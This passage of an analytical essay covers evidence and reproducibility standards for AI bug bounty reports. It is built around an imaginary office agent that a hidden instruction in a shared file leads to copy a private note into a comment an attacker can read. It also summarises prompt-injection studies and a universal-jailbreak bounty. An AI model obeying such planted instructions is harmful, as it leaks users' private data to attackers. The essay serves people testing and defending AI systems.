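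Dormann's objection is sound for conventional software, where a reviewer can type the same commands and see the same result. A recording is more useful for an AI failure that happens once in a hundred attempts, because the reviewer may never see it happen. A recording can also capture details the reporter forgot to write down. For example, it might show that Heron asked permission before posting the comment and the researcher clicked "yes" out of habit, which could lower the severity rating.

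A recording of the failure shows only one attempt. The researcher could record fifty attempts and send the best one, and the reviewer couldn't tell. It also leaves out custom instructions, saved memories and anything else that isn't on the screen. People can edit recordings, or use a browser's developer tools to change the text on a web page before they start recording.

An honest, unedited recording can still mislead if the model's output was false. OpenAI's security bounty rules, as shown on Bugcrowd in November 2025, list several such cases as hallucinations, including output that imitates a computer running code and output that falsely appears to reveal secrets. A video of either would accurately record the output, even though no code ran and no secrets were revealed.

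A reporter can make a recording more convincing by starting before the first prompt, opening a new chat on camera, showing the settings page and a clock, and leaving the video uncut. For Heron, the reporter should also switch to the attacker account in the recording and show the comment there.

### Session logs and tool calls

A session log records one interaction, including the prompts, outputs, times and identifiers. For an agent, the most useful entries are usually the tool calls, which are requests the model sends to the software around it, such as "open this note" or "post this comment".

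An agent's final message is a poor record of its actions. Heron might write "I have posted the note" when it has posted nothing, or it might post the note and mention only the picnic. A log might show that Heron opened the rota at 14:02:05, searched the user's notes at 14:02:09 and posted the comment at 14:02:14. From this, the reviewer could see that the leak happened and where the vendor could have stopped it.

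ChatGPT can run Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where running code is a normal feature. OpenAI requires anyone who believes they have run code outside the sandbox to include in their report the output of `uname -a`, a command that prints details of the operating system. OpenAI publishes an example of the output from inside the sandbox, which shows a version of the system's core software dated 2016. A reviewer can quickly reject a report whose output matches this example.

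The `uname` result has to come from the tool itself, because a language model can write a plausible one without running anything, just as it can invent a list of folders. The reporter should copy the tool's output from the log if the product provides one, and the vendor should compare it with its own records.

Reporters' access to logs varies by product. A coding agent on the reporter's own computer may save a detailed log there, and someone who uses an API can store each request and response. A hosted chatbot may show only a short list of actions, or none. The reporter's copy will usually omit the system prompt and the decisions of the vendor's filters. Some products display a summary of the model's reasoning, but that summary is also model-generated text and doesn't establish which actions the software took.

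A text log is easy to edit, so it is most useful when its times and identifiers match the vendor's records. Anthropic asks for supporting details such as logs and code to help it validate a report and reproduce the failure, but it doesn't say which logs or mention tool calls.

### Identifiers and the vendor's own records

A hosted service usually keeps records of the requests it receives, which may include the time, the account, the model that answered and the tools it used. An identifier in the report lets staff find the right records. Copying it is much less work for the reporter than describing all those details, and the vendor doesn't have to rely on the reporter's description.

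Microsoft's rules show how this can work. The Microsoft Copilot bounty asks reporters to put the conversation ID in the steps to reproduce. For an invitation-only event in February and March 2026, Microsoft asked researchers testing Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, to create a second link as well:

1. Type `/id` in the chat to get the conversation ID.
2. Click the thumbs-down button under Copilot's response and enter "MSRC report" followed by the ID.
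3. Submit a separate report through the security portal, with the same ID and a description of how the system should have behaved.

Microsoft gives no reason for the thumbs-down step. The feedback probably reaches the product team with some of the conversation's context, and the phrase "MSRC report" makes it easy to find. A reviewer could then match the feedback to the report in the portal.

Anthropic's identifiers mark the tester instead of the conversation. Bounty hunters must create their test accounts with an email address that HackerOne gives them, ending in `@wearehackerone.com`. They must also include their HackerOne username in their requests, in a header called `X-HackerOne-Handle`. A header is a line of information, normally hidden from users, that software sends with a web request. Anthropic can use the email address to find the test account and the header to find individual requests,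 including any that the researcher sent without logging in.

Anthropic says it requires both so it can investigate and confirm reports. The rules could also help its security staff tell a registered researcher from a real attacker. Anthropic's unpaid disclosure program, which Anthropic (2026) closed to new reports in May, included the same two rules among its conditions for presuming that a researcher was acting in good faith. Microsoft has a looser version, asking Copilot testers to include "MSOBB" in their account name where possible.

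A browser doesn't send the header by default, so a person who tests a chatbot through a web page needs an extension or another tool to add it. Someone who stumbles on a leak during ordinary use won't have set this up. If the leak is rare, repeating it with the right account and header may take many attempts.

Server records are the strongest evidence that a particular session took place, because the reporter can't edit them. They can confirm a failure that doesn't recur when the reviewer reruns the test. But an ID in the report is only useful if the vendor recorded the relevant details and the reviewer can still access them. The vendor may delete old conversations, restrict which employees can read them, or never have stored the tool calls. If Heron runs on another company's model, Heron's maker may have the document history while the model's developer has the only record of which model version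 answered.

A conversation ID may cover forty turns, so the report should also say which turn contains the failure. Many APIs return a separate ID with each response, which identifies the failure more precisely. A username in a header is weaker evidence because anyone can type someone else's name there.

A conversation ID is no use to people outside the company. If Heron's maker passes the report to the developer of the underlying model, the developer may not be able to look up a Heron conversation, but could still use the prompt and the input file to reproduce the failure.

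### Model, settings, access route, time and region

A reporter can usually copy the model's name from the model menu or the API response. The chatbot may give the wrong name if asked.

A report should give the model's settings as well as its name, including whether memory, web search and connected accounts were on, and whether the agent needed approval to act. If the reporter used an API, the report should also give the settings that control randomness. It should say whether the failure occurred on a website or in a phone app, because the same model may have different filters in each. It should also give the reporter's location, because vendors often release features in some countries first. A researcher in Lyon whose connection appears to come from Canada should give both locations.

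For online services, Microsoft's general list accepts a web address in place of a version number, but the address doesn't identify the model behind the product on a particular day. An outsider who reports a flaw in ChatGPT also can't name the affected commits (recorded changes to the code). OpenAI can be more exact when it reports flaws in other organizations' software. According to its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, these reports typically include an impact summary, reproduction steps or a proof of concept where possible, and the affected versions or range of commits.

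If the reporter can't tell which model version and system prompt were running, the best substitute is the exact time of the failure, with its time zone. The vendor's staff may be able to look up what was running at 14:02 UTC on 3 March. A vaguer time such as "Tuesday afternoon" may cover two versions if the vendor released an update during it.

The time of the failure matters in a Copilot report because Microsoft accepts only vulnerabilities that reproduce on the latest, fully patched version. If Microsoft updates the model between the report and the review, the time and the conversation ID may be the only way to show what the old version did.

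Vendors can reduce the uncertainty. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that run these programs, recommends freezing non-critical updates during a bounty and announcing emergency changes with a timestamp and version. A freeze is realistic for a two-week event, but few vendors would freeze a popular assistant for a year. HackerOne also suggests a resettable test environment filled with dummy data. This could be more useful over the long term, because a reviewer could restore the notes and documents the reporter had.

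### Proof of impact

A report must also show what the failure allows an attacker to do. Google judges the impact a reporter has demonstrated and gives no credit for theoretical impact. It often rejects reports of exposed API keys, the codes programs use to access a service, when the reporter doesn't describe a valid attack.

In the Heron case, the most important screenshot comes from the attacker account, because the comment on the shared rota shows that private text reached someone who shouldn't have it. If Heron had shown PLUM-7731-KETTLE only to the victim, who owns the note, nothing would have leaked.

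A planted string lets the researcher prove this without exposing anyone's real data. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* reports that OpenAI's safety bounty requires any victim account to be a test account the researcher owns.

The string should be long and random. A model could guess "SECRET123", but it is very unlikely to produce PLUM-7731-KETTLE by chance. The string must not appear in the rota or the prompt, and the researcher should use a new one for each run so that Heron can't repeat an old one from memory.

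One leaked string doesn't show how much else an attacker could take. Heron might handle a short note differently from a tax return, and might have trouble finding a particular file among 20,000. A reporter who writes "an attacker can read every document" after testing one note is guessing. The vendor can test the larger claim more easily because it can fill an account with realistic dummy files.

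Vendors can also make impact easier to prove. SecurityWeek reports that Google plans to release special configurations of Chrome in which researchers can demonstrate certain memory faults. An AI vendor could similarly offer test accounts with strings planted in the mail and documents. If a reporter extracted one of these strings, the vendor could check the result at once.

### Which items are compulsory?

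Vendors require fairly few items, although it is sometimes unclear whether an item is required or only requested. Microsoft, for instance, "requests" the conversation ID but reserves the right to reject submissions that don't meet its criteria.

| Program | Required | Requested or suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bounty (May 2026) | Reproducible steps, working proof of concept, HackerOne email alias, request header | The disclosure policy lists scripts, screenshots, recordings, logs and recommended fixes |
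| Microsoft Copilot bounty (April 2026) | Failure reproduces on the latest version | Conversation ID, attack vector, "MSOBB" in the account name |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot event (February–March 2026) | Failure reproduces on the latest version | Conversation ID, matching thumbs-down feedback, expected behaviour |
| Google general bounty (February 2025) | A valid attack scenario | Versions, steps, proof of concept with output such as a video, analysis of impact |
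| OpenAI security bounty (November 2025) | `uname -a` output for claims of code execution outside the sandbox | – |
| OpenAI safety bounty (March 2026) | Consistent reproduction; victim accounts that the researcher owns | Recommended mitigations, for the top reward |

Anthropic comes closest to requiring a trace in its own records, because its bounty makes the email alias and the header compulsory. The ID Microsoft requests is more useful for an AI failure, since it leads to the conversation itself. A program could reasonably ask for both.

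### How evidence affects pay

Under its February 2025 rules, Google multiplies a reward by 1.5 for an exceptional report and by 0.5 for a low-quality one. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google's AI program uses the same multipliers as its other programs. If the multipliers haven't changed since then, a low-quality report would halve the AI program's top base reward to $10,000.

A good report needs only several of the items on Google's list, which include version numbers, reliable steps to reproduce the failure, a quick demonstration and a short analysis of impact. Google also expects the reporter to answer questions. For an exceptional report, the reporter must also analyse the root cause and propose a patch or an effective mitigation, and extra recordings can't replace these.

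This is difficult for someone who can't see the model, its system prompt or the code around it. The researcher who tested Heron can't know why the model followed the hidden instruction. But she can see that Heron read a stranger's document and then posted private text without asking the user, and she can suggest that it ask first. Google's rules don't say how deep the analysis has to go when the vendor holds most of the relevant information.

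According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, OpenAI's safety bounty pays its top reward of $7,500 for high-severity issues that the reporter can reproduce consistently and that come with clear recommended steps or mitigations. A video of a single failure would not qualify for that reward.

Microsoft pays more for better reports, which it rates as low, medium or high quality. A medium-quality report of a Critical flaw in either AI-specific category earns $5,000. To move from low to medium, a report needs a reliable and minimized proof of concept. To move from medium to high, it mainly needs a detailed and correct analysis. Microsoft will assess reports submitted from 20 October 2026 under new requirements for a "complete" report.

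The existing report-quality levels suit ordinary software better than language models. A high-quality report must reproduce the bug without using a debugger to pause the program or change its memory, a condition that means little for a chatbot. Microsoft's sample of a high-quality report describes a flaw in Windows 10. The sample gives the expected and observed results separately, and this practice carries over well to language models. A reviewer may not know whether Heron is supposed to comment on shared files, so the reporter should say which action was wrong.

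Paying more for better reports gives reporters a reason to do work that would otherwise fall to the vendor. It can also penalize them for finding bugs that are hard to reproduce, such as a leak that happens in one run out of ten, even when they write the steps clearly.

### A weak report and a sufficient one

The two reports below describe the same Heron leak.

| Item | Weak report | Sufficient report |
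|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Heron exposes all private data" | Text in a shared document makes Heron copy a private note into a comment that the sharer can read |
| Setup | "I used a test account" | Two accounts that the reporter owns, with names; new victim account, three documents, memory off, comments allowed without approval |
| Prompt | "I asked for a summary" | Exact text of the only prompt, in a new chat |
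| Input | Screenshot of the rota | Original file with the hidden text marked, and a copy without it |
| Recording | Twenty seconds, starting after the prompt | One uncut video showing settings, clock, prompt and both accounts |
| Session log | None | Activity list showing the rota opened, the notes searched and the comment posted |
| Identifiers | None | Conversation ID for each run, and the turn where the leak occurs |
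| Version and time | "Latest version" | Model name from the menu, web app, France, 3 March 2026, 14:02 UTC |
| Frequency | "Works every time" | String leaked in 7 of 10 runs with the original file and 0 of 10 with the clean copy |
| Impact | "An attacker could steal anything" | The attacker account received one short note; larger accounts not tested |
| Suggested repair | "Fix your AI" | Ask the user before posting private text to a shared file |

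The weak report may be completely true. A reviewer trying to reproduce the failure would probably start by typing out the visible rota, which doesn't contain the attack. Heron would produce a normal summary, and the reviewer would have to ask for the file. The reply might arrive three days later, after an update.

With the sufficient report, the reviewer can upload the original file and use the same prompt and settings. If the string leaks, the clean copy helps show that the hidden text caused the leak. If nothing leaks, the reviewer can look up the conversation ID and check whether Heron posted the comment at 14:02:14. A matching entry confirms the event, and staff can then investigate whether an update has fixed the problem or only made it rarer.

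If the vendor's records contain the full conversation and every tool call, the uncut recording adds little, and a program could make it optional. The input file, the exact prompt, and the conversation ID with its time would provide most of what someone needs to reproduce the failure. If the vendor keeps no such records or has already deleted them, the recording may be the best remaining evidence that Heron posted the string.

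## How often must the behaviour recur to count as reproduced?

OpenAI accepts a report of a hijacked agent under its safety bounty only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. It sets no percentage for the program's other categories.

If Heron, the imaginary office assistant, belonged to OpenAI, the researcher's 7 leaks in 10 runs would seem to meet the company's threshold, but that would depend on details OpenAI left out of its announcement.

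### What the 50% rule leaves open

OpenAI gives no number of trials. One success in two attempts and 50 in 100 are both 50%, but the second is much stronger evidence. An attack with a true success rate of 30% has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, about a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten, and almost no chance of succeeding at least 50 times in 100.

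OpenAI also doesn't specify whether each attempt needs a new session, whether the attack has to work in a reviewer's account as well as in the reporter's test accounts, or which model version counts if the product changes before the review. It's also unclear whose attempts count. If a reporter succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts and a reviewer in 3 of 10, their combined 9 in 20 falls just short of the required rate.

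People can also disagree about which runs to include. Suppose a user asks a browser agent to find a cheap lamp, and the attacker's text is on the fourth page of results. In some runs the agent picks a lamp before it reaches that page. A reporter could leave those runs out because the agent never read the attack, or count them as failed attacks because the user came to no harm.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) shows how much the set-up can affect how often an attack succeeds. The experimenters added an attacker's instruction to the output of one tool and varied where that tool came in the agent's sequence of calls. The agent obeyed the instruction in 12 of 20 trials when the tool came first, 4 of 20 when it came second, 2 of 20 when it came third, and none when it came fourth or fifth. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so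 these rates are a poor guide to current products. Even so, a reporter testing this agent would pass OpenAI's rule with the tool in the first position but fail it badly with the tool in the second.

### What other programs ask for

Most other programs describe the required reliability in words instead of setting a number. Anthropic's public program requires a proof of concept but sets no success rate for it. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* looks for techniques that "reliably" produce forbidden answers, which must be shown over many questions. Microsoft's guide to good reports calls for a proof of concept that is reliable within a reasonable period of time. An attack that works once in 20 attempts could arguably meet that standard if a script makes the attempts in ten minutes.

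The terms of Mozilla's *0DIN bug bounty program*, updated on 2 October 2026, require a bug to affect the latest available generation of a model. The content manipulation category covers harmful or misleading data that an attacker can inject "predictably", but Mozilla doesn't say what success rate counts as predictable.

Google's old abuse rules have the strictest wording. They covered altered inputs that cause a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output", which, read literally, means the same output every time. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in a model by an attacker, qualified only if the attacker could trigger it reliably. Google set no such condition for prompt injection.

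Piao and colleagues quote Meta as excluding AI issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced". That phrase does not appear in the April 2026 version of Meta's scope page, where reproducibility is an explicit condition only for crashes in mobile apps. Meta may have dropped the requirement or moved it to another page. Meta considers ease of exploitation when it sets a bounty, so a low success rate could presumably reduce the payment.

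Reproducing a failure consistently can also help a reporter whose finding would otherwise be out of scope. Piao and colleagues class nine vendors as active supporters of AI reports, and four of them make exceptions to their exclusions for failures that are reproducible or come with a strong proof of concept.

Among these programs, only OpenAI publishes a percentage. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, claims that many conventional programs also require an exploit to work at least half the time, but it names none of them. Despite its gaps, OpenAI's number is more useful to a reporter than "consistently", because someone whose attack works 20% of the time knows to improve it before submitting.

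### What ten trials can show

If a reporter gets *k* successes in *n* independent trials, the natural estimate of the success rate is *k*/*n*. Six successes in ten trials give an estimate of 60%, but the true rate could be quite different. A Wilson interval gives a range of rates that fit the result reasonably well. If many reporters each ran a set of trials and calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

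With *p* standing for *k*/*n*, the two ends of the interval are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With six successes in ten, *p* + *z*²/2*n* is 0.792, the part after the ± sign is 0.359, and the divisor is 1.384. The interval therefore runs from (0.792 − 0.359)/1.384, or about 31%, to (0.792 + 0.359)/1.384, or about 83%. With 60 successes in 100, it runs from about 50% to 69%.

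So a reporter with six successes in ten has shown that the attack works fairly often, but not that it works at least half the time. Eight successes would still leave the lower end of the interval at 49%, so she would need nine to put the whole interval above 50%. The twelve successes in twenty at the first position in the GPT-4o mini experiment don't show that the attack works at least half the time either, because their interval runs from 38.7% to 78.1%.

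A program could ignore the interval and just count successes. If it requires five in ten, an attack with a true success rate of 60% will fail about 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% will pass about 37% of the time. The second error is more common because exactly five successes counts as a pass. With 100 trials and a requirement of 50 successes, both error rates fall to 3% or less.

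Ten trials give much better evidence of whether hidden text causes a leak than of whether it does so at least half the time. The researcher who tested Heron got seven leaks in ten runs with the original file and none in ten with the clean copy. The interval for the original is 40% to 89%, so the true rate could be below half. The interval for the clean copy is 0% to 28%, which doesn't overlap, so she has good evidence that the hidden text causes the leak. If the text made no difference and the seven leaks fell at random among the twenty runs, all seven would land on the original file only about once in 650 times.

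All of this assumes the reporter includes every run. If her attack works 40% of the time, she could run three batches of ten and submit only the best, which would contain at least five successes about 75% of the time.

Stopping at a convenient moment is even more effective. Suppose a reporter keeps testing until at least half of her attempts have succeeded. If the true success rate *p* is below 50%, her chance of ever reaching that point is 2*p*. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and she can stop there. If it fails, which has probability 1 − *p*, the chance that her successes ever equal her failures is *p*/(1 − *p*), a standard result for random walks. Multiplying these two probabilities adds another *p* to the total. An attack that works 40% of the time therefore has an 80% chance of reaching the 50% threshold. Requiring a fixed number of trials, chosen before testing begins,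 removes this advantage.

Requiring more trials also places demands on the vendor, whose hosted assistant may block an account that uploads the same suspicious file 100 times. HackerOne advises companies to set request limits high enough for researchers to test thoroughly without being blocked. Otherwise, a reporter may be unable to collect the evidence that a strict threshold requires.

### How long should a reviewer keep trying?

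The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer, who has less time to spend on each report. If the true rate is 8%, three attempts will all fail about 78% of the time, and the reviewer needs 36 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. For a true rate *p*, the number of attempts needed is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), rounded up, which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

| True success rate | Chance that three attempts all fail | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success |
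|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 8% | 78% | 36 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |

If it takes four minutes to reset Heron's test accounts and run the attack, a reviewer would spend 20 minutes on an attack with a 50% success rate, 2.4 hours at 8%, and about 20 hours at 1%. A script could save much of the staff time, but someone has to write it and check what it counts as a success.

Google says its staff sometimes try to reproduce an issue to generate logs before passing it to a product team. Even a reviewer who believes the report may therefore have to repeat the attack until it works.

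The reporter can help by stating the success rate, which the reviewer needs to interpret failed attempts. If an attack works 70% of the time, three failures in a row will happen only about 3% of the time, so the reviewer should suspect a mistake in the set-up or a change in the product. If it works 8% of the time, three failures in a row are likely.

The number of trials behind the reported rate also matters. The post on tianpan.co gives the example of a researcher who claims 12 successes in 50 attempts, or 24%. If the true rate were exactly 24%, a reviewer would see eleven failures in a row about 5% of the time. But the lower end of the Wilson interval for 12 in 50 is 14%, and at that rate eleven straight failures would happen nearly one time in five. Eleven failures therefore give the reviewer grounds to doubt the claim but don't refute it.

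*Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection* (Selvi, 2024) describes an injection meant to make an application answer "Secure". The application answered "Insecure" the first time, but the same input worked when Selvi repeated it. Selvi also warns that a model may invent a list of its instructions, which reviewers could mistake for a successful attack. Selvi advises repeating the same input or small variations of it, and then verifying any success.

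Small variations are useful for finding a weakness, but they make a success rate harder to interpret. If a reviewer tries ten slightly different files and three work, the 30% is an average over the ten files and doesn't show how often the reporter's file works.

The GPT-4o mini experiment used a check that suits agents well. It counted a trial as a success only if the attacker's chosen target appeared in the details of an action that the agent requested through a tool. This never happened in 20 trials without an injected instruction. The Wilson interval for that result is 0% to 16.1%, whereas the simplest margin-of-error formula gives 0% to 0%, which is clearly too narrow. A reviewer who sees no leaks in 20 attempts should therefore be careful about calling a product safe, since an attack with an 8% success rate would produce that result about 19% of the time.

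### When trials are not independent

The formulas apply to independent trials with the same chance of success, and repeated runs in a single chat don't meet those conditions. After the first leak, PLUM-7731-KETTLE is in the conversation, and Heron may repeat it without opening the private note again. If Heron refuses at first, the refusal also stays in the conversation and may make another refusal more likely. Ten attempts in one session may therefore provide little more information than one or two attempts in new sessions.

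Running each attempt in a new session helps, but an assistant with memory can carry information between sessions. Vendors may also test an update on some users before releasing it to everyone. If the attack always works on one version and never on the other, the reporter could succeed in all ten attempts while the reviewer succeeds in none, though neither made a mistake. Testing from several accounts would reveal the pattern more quickly than testing 100 times from one.

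Developers using a model through an API can often set its temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. At temperature zero, which the GPT-4o mini experiment used, identical runs tend to give identical answers, so twenty repeats of one task would be closer to one trial than to twenty. Twenty different tasks would give more information, but the result would describe how well the attack carries over between tasks. A success rate for a product should come from tests at the settings its users have.

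An unannounced model update causes a more serious problem, because trials before and after it test different systems. If an attack worked in nine of ten runs before an update and one of ten afterward, the combined rate of 50% describes neither version. Reporters should keep the two sets of results separate and include the date and time of each run to help the vendor do the same.

Small samples can make it hard to tell whether an update happened. Suppose the reporter gets six successes in ten on Monday and the reviewer gets two in ten on Thursday. The intervals, 31% to 83% and 6% to 51%, overlap considerably. If nothing changed and the eight successes fell at random among the twenty runs, the reporter would still get six or more of them about 8% of the time. Checking the vendor's release records could be a much faster way to find out than running more trials.

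Changing the underlying model can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to attack agents built on 13 models. When the organizers tried successful attacks on other models, the attacks that had succeeded against the most robust models worked 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks on less robust models rarely worked on more robust ones. A vendor that moves its product to a more robust model may therefore reduce a reported attack's success rate to almost nothing, even if it has not looked at the report.

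Unless the vendor freezes updates, a program needs a rule about which version counts. Mozilla tries to validate bugs within two weeks but doesn't specify whether the latest generation means the one available at submission or at validation. For a fair comparison, the vendor could keep the old version available to reviewers.

### Should a rare failure count?

An attacker can also repeat an attempt. If an attack by email works 8% of the time, sending it to 36 people gives the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. The same 36 attempts would take the reviewer 2.4 hours, but the attacker can make them in a few seconds. Repeating an attack is harder when each failure alerts the victim or the vendor blocks the sender.

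A single success may be enough if the harm is irreversible. A user can delete an unwanted comment from a shared document, but may never recover money that an agent sent to a stranger. Most banks would worry about an attack that caused such a transfer in 5% of attempts.

Recent research suggests that a low success rate on one attempt is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. *IterInject* (2026) tested four models, on 248 cases each, against attacks that change after each failure. The attacks succeeded in 635 of the 992 cases, and the first success came at about the third attempt on average. Successes per model ranged from 86 for GLM-5.1 to 237 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

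*IterInject* attributes 616 of the 635 successes to revisions rather than the starting text, but this split may be unreliable. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it attributes all but 8 of the 237 successes to revisions, yet the average first success was at attempt 1.62, counting the starting text as attempt 1. If nearly every success had needed a revision, the average would be close to 2 or higher. The total number of successes doesn't depend on the split.

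The competition produced much lower rates. Its 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts, and 8,648 of them (about 3%) succeeded. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, although participants could see the whole conversation. To succeed, an attack had to meet concealment rules and make the agent carry out a harmful action.

Some of these attacks might still meet OpenAI's rule, which concerns how often the same text works when repeated. The competition's rates don't measure that, because they are averages over many different texts from contestants, most of which probably never worked. A text that succeeded once might work nine times in ten if someone repeated it unchanged.

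The post on tianpan.co argues against a 50% requirement. Its example is an agent that makes a million tool calls a day and an injection that works 8% of the time, which would produce 80,000 unauthorized transfers a day. That calculation assumes that every call is under attack. A better estimate of expected harm is the number of attacked interactions times the success rate times the average loss. If one call in 100,000 contained the attack, there would be ten attacked calls and 0.8 unauthorized transfers a day. That is still about 290 transfers a year, enough to support the post's argument, but the case for urgency is much weaker. The vendor may not know how many interactions are under attack, and the number could rise quickly once a working attack becomes public.

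The main arguments for a threshold are that it limits the work of review and filters out chance outputs. A program that accepts failures seen in only 1% of attempts may need hundreds of attempts to check each one. A model may also write an odd sentence once in 200 conversations without any attack, and a reporter who tests long enough will find one.

The argument about the effort of checking reports is strong for a small security team that checks them by hand. The argument that a result could be due to chance is strong for strange or offensive text, which a model can produce for many reasons. It is much weaker when a planted string from a private note appears in the attacker's account, because one verified success is then enough to show that data leaked.

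A low rate still makes the cause harder to establish. At a rate of 8%, 50 runs with the original file would typically produce four leaks, and 50 with the clean copy would produce none. If the hidden text had no effect, all four leaks would occur in runs with the original file about 6% of the time. With 100 runs of each and eight leaks against none, that chance falls to about 0.3%. A reporter would need far more than the twenty trials that were enough for the Heron leak.

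The *IterInject* results also give some support to a threshold. If a few revisions can turn a failing attack into a working one, a reporter with a weak attack may be able to strengthen it before submitting. But the vendor then learns about the weakness later, and the reporter spends the extra time making an attack more dangerous.

### A threshold that varies

A program could vary the threshold according to how easily an attacker can try again. For example, it could keep OpenAI's 50% threshold but apply it to the chance of at least one success across all the attempts an attacker could realistically make. For *m* independent attempts, the required success rate per attempt is 1 − 0.5^(1/*m*).

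| Attempts the attacker can make | Required success rate | Reviewer's attempts for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 6.7% | 44 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 433 |

OpenAI's rule fits an attacker who gets a single chance. This is reasonable if the victim has to open a particular page once and would notice a failure. It is too strict for an assistant that automatically reads every incoming email, since an attacker could send ten messages as easily as one.

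Severity can change the target as well. For an irreversible payment, a vendor might want to know about any attack with at least a 10% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. The required success rate would then be about 1% per attempt.

Google's old abuse rules offer a partial precedent because they paid for serious attacks even when those attacks were improbable. The rules set rewards by impact and probability. A high-impact attack earned up to $13,337 if its probability was high and $1,337 if it was low, while an attack that was low on both earned only public credit. "Probability" covered obstacles such as having to guess a victim's ID, and the likelihood that the victim would notice, but not the attack's success rate.

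The same approach could apply to success rates. The post on tianpan.co suggests paying in proportion to the demonstrated rate, so that an attack that works 80% of the time earns more than one that works 2% of the time. Measurement error would also matter less. Under a fixed threshold of five successes in ten, one unlucky run can cost a reporter the whole reward, while under a sliding scale it would lower the payment slightly.

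But a fixed threshold is easier to apply. Reporters can check it before they submit, and two reviewers are likely to reach the same decision. With a sliding threshold, a reporter might argue that an attacker could send 1,000 emails, and the vendor might reply that its spam filter would stop them after five. Google left the final amount to a panel's discretion, so reporters have little basis for predicting it.

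A vendor could avoid some of these disputes by publishing a separate threshold for each type of attack. For example, it could require a 50% success rate when the victim must click or approve something, and 5% when the attack arrives by email and needs no action from the victim. Microsoft makes a similar distinction in its severity ratings. At a 5% success rate, a reviewer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, so the vendor would probably have to automate the test to offer the lower threshold.

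## How is a weakness in the model itself proved?

A single appearance of PLUM-7731-KETTLE in the attacker's account shows that Heron leaked a private note. A claim about the model itself is harder to prove because it concerns how the model tends to behave across many inputs, and one answer is only one observation of that behavior.

Anthropic took this view when it announced a jailbreak bounty in August 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, the company wanted flaws that were repeatable and could produce a variety of bad outputs. It would not accept a report that a model could give out credit card information in one specific, non-repeatable instance. A vendor learns little from one more example if it already believes that people can jailbreak every deployed model to some extent, and Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios that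 this was broadly recognized.

A prompt that works every time may still expose only a narrow weakness. A chatbot that should decline to write insults might always write one about a neighbour's hat but refuse every other target. If a report tested only the hat, the success rate would be 100%, but the vendor wouldn't know how large the gap in its safeguards was.

The same problem arises when nobody is attacking the model. For example, lawyers have filed court briefs containing cases that a chatbot invented. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) ask whether such harms reflect a system's known failure rate or a deeper problem that the vendor should investigate and disclose. A vendor can't tell which from a copy of the brief alone.

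Some programs therefore ask for a pattern across several outputs. In a fixed challenge, the vendor writes a set of questions and the reporter looks for one technique that gets the model to answer all of them. In a statistical report, the reporter collects a sample of outputs and argues that together they contradict the vendor's claims about the model.

### Anthropic's ten questions

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced bounties of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that gets the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Participants tested an unreleased safeguard that used classifiers, models that check the main model's input and output and block text they classify as dangerous.

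According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic was particularly concerned about universal jailbreaks because someone without scientific training would need help with many steps of a weapons project and couldn't check the answers. If a project needed ten answers and an attacker had a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use the same 60% in a simplified model that also counts partial answers. They call the model illustrative because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

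About 800 people applied. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 participants in all. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Each participant received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a description of how the safeguard worked.

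To decide whether the model had really answered a question, Anthropic first put the question to a model without safeguards and made a checklist of the information in its answers. A language model then counted how many items on the checklist appeared in the participant's output. An output passed if its score was at least half the average score of the unguarded model's answers.

Suppose the forbidden question were how to bake a sourdough loaf, and the unguarded model usually covered ten of the twelve items on the list. A participant's output would then need to cover five. Usable instructions could do that, but so could an essay on the history of bread that mentioned flour, water, salt, starter and an oven.

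Payment rose with the number of questions answered. For most of the program, participants could submit a report, learn which outputs had passed, and resubmit once. They also had to send the message IDs of their attempts. If a report passed on at least two questions, Anthropic used the IDs to retrieve the exact inputs and outputs from its records and graded them again, so participants could not gain by inventing a good answer.

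Participants submitted 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues set aside 28, mostly because they were not applicable or attacked the wrong subject, and analysed the other 85. No report passed all ten questions, though nine reports passed more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed more than five.

Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, so most or all of the money was for partial results. Almost $3,000 of the total went to participants for answering surveys about their hours. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at about 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the average bounty payment was roughly $20 an hour.

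### How much the result depended on the test

The classifiers in this test would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot site, so the company could not have released them in that form. The result showed that a safeguard could withstand these testers for the length of the test, but not that one usable in a product could.

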